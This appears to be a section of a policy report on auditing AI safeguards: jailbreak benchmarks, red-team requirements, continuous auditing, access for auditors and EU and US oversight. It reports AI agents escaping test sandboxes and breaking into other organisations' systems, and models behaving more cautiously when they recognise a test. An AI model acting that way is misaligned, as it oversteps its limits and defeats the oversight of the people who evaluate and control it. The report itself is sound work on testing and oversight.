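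The judge's errors also affect these results. Timm and colleagues used a language model to score replies and compared its scores with human labels on 600 examples. The model wrongly reported a success in 2.3 per cent of the failures and missed 23.6 per cent of the successes. In biology it missed 33 per cent of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed to count as universal. The misses are probably concentrated in weaker answers, because the team found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the misses make a count of zero in biology weaker evidence that a defence holds.

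Time and cost measure only how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak the first time. The finder can publish it, and anyone can then use it for free until the developer repairs the safeguard. A standard that used either measure would therefore also need a deadline for repairs.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, the consortium behind the Croissant data format, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack than normally. In version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, from October 2026, Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first directly and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. There were 24 requests for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The "resilience gap" is the share of safe replies to the direct requests minus the share of safe replies to the disguised ones.

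The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The rise was largest where models normally refuse most reliably. For violent crime, the share rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent, although the first figure represents only three of 192 replies. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points.

Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. The results don't show whether these models recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or replied in a form that the judge couldn't decode. A developer could produce the same pattern by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests with odd formatting. Maple and colleagues recommend reading the scores alongside measures of capability, because a system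 that does nothing is "vacuously safe", but they don't report a rate of wrongful refusals.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On 859 human-labelled replies, most labelled by one person, it classified 16.4 per cent of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9 per cent of the safe ones as unsafe. The second rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because even a set of entirely safe replies would then score 37.9 per cent unsafe, about twice the reported total. The judge must have made fewer such mistakes in the main test, perhaps because the labelled replies were harder to assess. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise and grade each model relative to a reference model. This removes errors that affect all models equally, but not errors that are more common with one model's style of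 reply.

An earlier version of the benchmark, 0.5, found a gap of 19.8 points for text models. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, and Maple and colleagues advise against concluding that models had become much safer.

### Why a public test wears out

Once a test is public, a developer can train its model on the questions or write a filter that blocks them. If a filter recognises all 500 jailbreaks in a published set, their success rate falls to zero, but an attacker who rewords one may get through as easily as before. Developers can do this without meaning to cheat, since blocking published jailbreaks is a normal part of maintaining a safeguard. Publishing the judge that scores the replies causes a similar problem, because a developer can adjust its model's replies until they pass.

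The UK AI Security Institute notes that models can sometimes tell testing from deployment. If a model is more cautious when a request resembles a test, its score would overstate how cautious it is in ordinary use.

Keeping the test secret is the easiest remedy, and it still allows a fair comparison between models. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, the names of the techniques and the judge's settings, but lets authorised auditors examine them. However, a tester can't put a secret question to a commercial API without sending it to the developer, which may keep it in its logs. This is one reason version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark covers only open-weight models, which MLCommons can test without sharing the prompts with the developer. For a commercial model, the tester would need either a binding promise from the developer not to keep the prompts or enough questions to retire each one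 after use.

Fresh human attackers don't depend on a fixed list of attacks, and in Nasr and colleagues' study they found weaknesses that the automated search missed. They are expensive, and their results are hard to compare because one team may be better than another. A tester could calibrate a team by also giving it a system with a known weakness. If the team doesn't find that weakness, its failure to break the developer's system is weak evidence that the system is secure.

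A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each weakness they report, attracts more people and a wider range of ideas, but its results are harder to interpret. If nobody claims the reward, the safeguard may be strong, the reward may be too small, or somebody may have found a jailbreak and not reported it. Bounties are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for showing that none exist.

Developers need to repeat these tests when the system changes. In Timm and colleagues' expert attacks, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four areas were similar or higher for the newer model. A developer that retested only biology would have reported a clear improvement. Developers also cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack, since the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between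 capability and resistance to attack.

A sensible programme would run a secret automated test after every update, because it takes few resources to run, and would use human attackers before a release and at regular intervals. A bounty could run continuously alongside both.

### A specimen requirement

Demand for precise rules on such tests seems to be strong. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-level attack testing second among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness, though some of the authors work for a company that sells this testing. For a commercial chatbot, a requirement might read as follows:

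> Five outside testers shall attack the version that customers use before release, after every change to the model or its safeguards, and at least every six months. They shall know how the safeguards work but have only a customer's access, with 200 working hours in total and $20,000 for computing. They shall try to get answers to 50 secret requests in each listed danger area, and two specialists shall judge the answers. The system fails if the testers obtain usable answers to more than five requests in any area. In the same week, the system shall refuse no more than 0.5 per cent of 10,000 harmless requests from ordinary traffic, and no more than 5 per cent of 1,000 harmless requests about the listed areas.

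The second limit on refusals is needed because few customers ask about viruses. If biology made up 0.3 per cent of ordinary traffic, a system could refuse every biology question and still meet the first limit.

A 200-hour test is nearly 30 times as long as the UK AI Security Institute needed to get past the harder of its two systems. But in Anthropic's public challenge of 2025, participants worked for about 3,700 hours in total and four of them got past every question, which is one success for every 925 hours. At that rate, a 200-hour test would have only about a 19 per cent chance of finding one. Experts who know how the safeguards work should be faster than the public, but a developer could still pass the test with a weakness that a large crowd would find within a week.

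A developer could also pass dishonestly, or at least too easily:

- It could hire several teams and report only the one that failed. If each team has a 70 per cent chance of breaking a weak system, the chance that at least one of five teams fails is 83 per cent. The standard could prevent this by making the developer register each test in advance and publish every result.
- It could recognise the testers' accounts and apply stricter filters to them, while measuring refusals on everyone else. The testers should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, and send the harmless requests from the same accounts.
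- It could slow down replies or close accounts quickly, so that the testers spend their 200 hours waiting. Account bans are a genuine safeguard, but the clock should stop during delays that real attackers could avoid by opening more accounts.
- It could replace refusals with vague answers. A customer who asks how vaccines work and gets three empty sentences hasn't technically been refused, so the judges should also check whether the answers to harmless requests are useful.
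- It could avoid retests by describing an update as maintenance. Yet if every small change really did require 200 hours of human work, developers might put off urgent repairs. The secret automated test would be enough for small changes, provided that a clear drop in its results triggered the full one.

The list of dangerous areas is harder to fix, because developers will concentrate on whatever the standard names. The UK AI Security Institute already finds that protection is much weaker outside biological misuse. The standard could let testers add one area of their choice to each test without telling the developer in advance. They would also need a set of harmless requests for that area, or the developer could pass by refusing anything unfamiliar.

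## Who checks compliance, and with what access

A requirement to hire outside testers only works if someone can enforce it and the testers get enough access to do the work. Most developers still choose their own testers. A company's claim that it had an outside audit may refer to anything from an afternoon spent reading its policies to a month spent attacking its model.

### Four ways to check a claim

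Standards bodies use the term "conformity assessment" for any procedure that shows whether a product or company meets a requirement. There are four main kinds:

| Route | What the checker examines | Evidence | Who usually pays | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own declaration | Whatever the requirement covers | The developer's own files and tests | The developer | The developer has made a claim that a regulator can hold it to |
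| Certification of a management system | Policies, responsibilities and procedures | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | The developer, as the certifier's client | The company had suitable procedures and appeared to follow them |
| Technical testing by an outside body | The model and its safeguards | The model's replies, and sometimes its weights or logs | The developer, or a government institute | How one version held up against particular attacks |
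| Inspection by a regulator | Compliance with the law | Written answers, documents and possibly the model | Mostly taxpayers | The regulator found no breach in what it examined |

A developer's own declaration is the weakest evidence, but European law relies on it heavily. Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system normally assesses its own system and then signs a declaration of conformity. The provider must keep the technical documentation so that an inspector can later check the declaration against it.

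Outside certification and testing are weaker when the developer pays for them, because a firm that gives a failing result may lose the client. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

### A certified management system is not a tested model

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certifier checks, for example, that the organisation assesses risks, gives named people responsibility for them and corrects its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certifiers, such as the competence of their auditors.

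Suppose a company's procedure requires a red team to attack every model before release and a manager to then decide whether to go ahead. The auditor asks for the last four reports and finds a signed decision on each. The company could pass even if all four reports describe successful jailbreaks, because the auditor checks that someone considered the results, not whether the model is hard to break. The company may also replace the model several times before the auditor returns.

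EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, gives a presumption of conformity, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't. But this presumption, too, covers only procedures, namely those that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, such as risk management and monitoring after release. Facts about a particular system, including its test results, belong in separate technical documentation.

Good procedures are still valuable, because a company that has decided in advance who can withdraw a model will probably react faster when somebody finds a backdoor. But a customer who wants to know whether the model has a backdoor needs a different kind of check.

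### How continuous auditing turns a requirement into a number

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) is a voluntary specification for checking an AI system itself and rechecking it as it changes. An organisation first collects the requirements that apply to its system. If they conflict, the law takes priority, followed by harmonised standards, then industry practice and company policy. The organisation then translates each requirement into something that software can measure.

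One of ETSI's worked examples is an invented company whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies:

1. The company combines parts of the AI Act and EU data protection law into one requirement, that no readable personal data may appear in the assistant's answers or logs.
2. It classifies the requirement under privacy and accountability, and records the risk behind it, which is that a summary might reveal a customer's name or phone number.
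3. It chooses a metric, the share of answers and log entries in which a scanner finds personal data, and sets a limit of 0.5 per cent.
4. It sets up the scanner, which uses one program to recognise names and another to find patterns such as e-mail addresses. The company keeps the results for 180 days.
5. The scanner runs every week and whenever the company deploys a new version.
6. In the example report, the scanner finds personal data in 0.3 per cent of entries, so the system's status is "conformant".

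The requirement allowed no personal data, but the metric allows it in 0.5 per cent of entries. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. That is reasonable, but if the assistant produces a million entries a month, the reported 0.3 per cent is 3,000 entries. If all of those were real leaks and the scanner missed the same number, the true rate would be 0.6 per cent and the system should have failed. The specification requires companies to identify known sources of error in their measurements, yet the example report gives a single figure with no margin of error.

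A second example shows a system failing. An invented company supplies an online shop with a model that forecasts demand. The shop's customers change their habits, so the data the model was trained on no longer match current sales. The supplier measures the change with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the training data in category i, and pᵢ is that category's share of current data. Suppose half the orders in the training data were for less than €20, but only a quarter of current orders are. The index is −0.25 × ln(0.5) + 0.25 × ln(1.5), or about 0.27. The supplier in ETSI's example also measures 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The software changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the supplier has eight days to carry out a plan that includes retraining the model.

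Reassessments can be planned, for example weekly or after an update, or prompted by a warning sign such as changing data, worse performance or a security anomaly. The evidence can include logs, weights, samples of data, code, settings, test results and incident reports. An outside auditor can receive the results automatically through an API. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certifier's software could renew or withdraw as new results arrive.

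A company that builds on somebody else's model can have its software look up the supplier's current status. This would save thousands of customers from repeating the same checks, but they would all depend on the limits the supplier chose.

Under the specification, the provider defines the scope, picks the metrics and runs the measurements. An outside auditor verifies or accepts these choices "where applicable". In a self-assessment, the provider also reviews the results and issues the statement of conformity. If the provider accepts a risk instead of reducing it, the assessment no longer covers that risk, so a provider could accept the risk of prompt injection, never measure it and still report that its system conforms.

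### Test systems that reached the internet

In the summer of 2026, several developers found out by accident how well their controls worked when they tested models' hacking skills in sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no route to the outside world. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped one through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700.

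According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic then reviewed over 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In these cases the sandbox was connected to the internet because somebody had misconfigured it.

An auditor checking the plans for these tests would have read that the sandboxes were isolated. Reading a sample of the logs might not have helped much either. If each of Anthropic's three incidents was a single run, a random sample of 300 runs would have had only about a 0.6 per cent chance of including any of them.

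A direct test would have been much more useful for the configuration mistake. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. A continuous audit could count the sandboxes from which the program got through, with a limit of zero. The same program would probably not have found OpenAI's problem, because an ordinary connection attempt doesn't exploit an unknown flaw. To guard against such flaws, a developer needs a second barrier outside the first and an alarm that goes off when anything crosses between them. An auditor can test the alarm by deliberately opening a route and timing the response.

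Anthropic had announced in January 2025 that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The incidents show that a customer can infer little from such a certificate about whether a particular control works. The certifier need not have made a mistake, since a company can have a sensible procedure for setting up sandboxes and still set one up wrongly.

Developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission, but they can report only those they notice. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that companies had sent reports but that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing.

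### What the European Commission can demand

Besides imposing fines, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

So far the European Commission has mainly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks about compliance.

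*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the AI Office's letters had the mild title "Simple request for information". But requests to providers of general-purpose models must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen said all the companies that received the safety questions had replied.

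On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said investigations could follow. Hardwareluxx had reported in October that the Commission had not yet found a breach or imposed a penalty over the incidents.

Written answers have the same weakness as a developer's own declaration, because the company under examination writes them. If they are not enough, Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model and to request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. Such an evaluation would give much stronger evidence than a questionnaire. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may help with faults that employees know about but that are missing from the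 documents.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the sandbox incidents. Some lawyers think it doesn't apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad reading could set off the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies. Even if the courts accept that reading, the Commission could act only after an escape, and an inspector would have a much weaker legal basis for checking the sandbox beforehand.

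The postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so for now EN 18286 is mainly useful for preparation. The delay gives CEN and CENELEC time to finish the standards on cybersecurity and datasets, but a company designing a medical or hiring system today has to work from drafts. For continuous auditing, ETSI expects harmonised standards to supply precise test methods and limits, and until they do, each provider has to justify its own.

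### The voluntary accord in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company has internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, including for the possibility that they hack into systems unintentionally.
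2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from both sets of auditors.

The outside auditor is rightly asked to find out whether the controls work, not just whether they exist. An auditor who took that seriously would try to escape the sandbox. But the accord doesn't specify how to test anything or who the auditors will be. It has no penalties, and no government agency supervises compliance. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". A company could hire a firm to review its documents and say that it had kept its promise.

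The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They know the technology best, but they would be writing the rules for their own audits, and the accord does not include smaller developers in those meetings.

Firmer arrangements may follow. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), which would be about 1 February 2027.

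### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who sees only what the developer chooses to show can't do much more than repeat the developer's claims. More access makes the audit more reliable, but it also gives a careless or dishonest auditor more to lose or steal. It therefore helps to ask how little access would be enough for each claim:

| Claim to check | Least access that would usually be enough | What the auditor could leak |
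|---|---|---|
| The chatbot resists jailbreaks | Ordinary customer accounts | Jailbreaks that work |
| Every training document has a record | A random sample of documents with their records | Personal data and licensed text |
| A scan finds no backdoor | The weights, or a supervised scan on the developer's computers | The whole model |
| Staff investigate suspicious accounts | Logs and case files | Customers' private conversations |
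| Sandboxes have no route to the internet | Permission to run programs inside them | Weak points in the network |

Only one of these checks requires the weights. A developer that gave copies to five testing companies would have five more places to protect, and a thief could target the one with the worst security.

ETSI's continuous auditing limits what certifiers and regulators see. The developer has all the documentation. A certifier gets the test protocols, results and audit logs, while a regulator gets the system's status, any deviations and a list of the legal requirements each result relates to. This reduces the number of parties with access to confidential information. However, a regulator without the test protocol can't tell how hard a test the "conformant" system passed, so it should at least be able to request the protocol.

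Auditors can also cause accidents. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen's list of organisations that had lost control of AI agents included independent bodies that evaluate models. A standard that gives testers access to a dangerous model should therefore hold them to the same sandbox rules as the developer.

### On-site review, embedded evaluators and secure enclaves

In an on-site review, auditors visit the developer, work on its computers and take away only their notes, so the weights and logs stay in the building. This suits checks with a clear end, such as looking up 300 training documents. But the developer prepares for the visit and controls the computers, so it could show the auditors a safer model than the one its customers use. To guard against this, the auditors can hash the weights they tested and compare the result with the hash of the weights on the servers that customers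 use, using hardware attestation where the chips support it.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for months, so they can see daily practice, including whether anyone reads the alerts and whether engineers switch off a control that slows them down. They are more likely than visitors to notice a wrongly configured sandbox, because they can be present each time someone sets one up. But a long stay also gives a spy more time, so evaluators would need the same vetting and supervision as staff. They may also come to like their colleagues or hope for a job with the company. A standard could limit each posting to a year, have an outside body pay their salaries, and allow them to report a serious problem to the regulator without the company's approval.

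A secure enclave works like the sealed cluster proposed for confidential audits of training data. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads a test, and only the agreed result comes out. The auditor never handles the weights, and the developer need not see the secret questions if the hardware protects both sides. This suits a fixed test that the auditor wants to repeat after every update, but it is less suitable for human attackers, who need to read the model's replies to plan their next attempt.

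Even a short test result can leak a secret. A 32-byte encryption key is 256 bits long, so malicious test software could encode it in 256 yes-or-no answers. Both sides should therefore review the software before it runs, or the enclave should report only totals, such as "7 of 256 attacks succeeded". A total between 0 and 256 can carry only about 8 bits, so malicious software would need at least 32 such reports to leak the key.

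Continuous auditing raises a related problem, because a live connection to an outside auditor is another route by which data could leave a protected network. In a facility with a strict limit on outgoing data, the developer could instead send a signed summary once a day. A thousand results would take up perhaps 100 kilobytes, a tiny part of the 274-megabyte daily allowance in the earlier bandwidth example.

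For a developer with very dangerous models, the best arrangement probably combines embedded evaluators who watch daily practice, an enclave for the repeated tests, and an outside team that attacks the public service through ordinary accounts. A small developer of a weak model would need only the outside team and an occasional visit.

### Late standards, costs and false assurance

One objection to relying on standards is that they arrive too late. The Commission cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act more than two years after the Act became law, and developers had released several generations of models by then. The objection is strongest for tests of attacks, which change quickly, and weaker for basic checks. Testing whether a sandbox allows outside connections required no new standard, and TS 104 008 had offered a way to schedule such a check six months before the Hugging Face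 incident.

Another objection is that assessment favours large companies. Before starting continuous auditing under ETSI's specification, an organisation needs monitoring equipment, experts in both AI and auditing, a training programme for staff and a named owner for each system's risks. If this cost €500,000 a year, it would take half the revenue of a company earning €1 million, but only 0.05 per cent for one earning €1 billion. Letting small companies reuse their suppliers' assessment results would reduce the cost.

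Small developers sometimes comply better than large ones. In the AI Accountability Lab's grading of training-data summaries, Pleias, a small developer, did far better than OpenAI and Anthropic. Small developers can do well when the amount of work depends on how complicated their models are, but a fixed list of required staff and equipment is much harder for them to meet.

The most serious objection to certification is that it can make people trust a system that isn't secure. Older security certification gives some reason to worry. The US retailer Target passed an assessment under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and about two months later attackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it. One case can't show whether certified companies suffer fewer thefts than others, but it shows that a company can suffer a very large theft soon after being certified.

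An audit can also give false assurance if it checks an AI developer only against the developer's own safety framework. Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised little security for the weights of even very dangerous models in the frameworks that Nevo compared with RAND's security levels. A thorough auditor could have confirmed that both companies were following those frameworks, and a reader might have concluded that the weights were safe from a foreign intelligence agency.

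Better labelling would prevent some of these misunderstandings. A standard could require every certificate to state on its first page which model version the auditors examined and when, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and which attacks they tried. If they tried none, the certificate should state that too.
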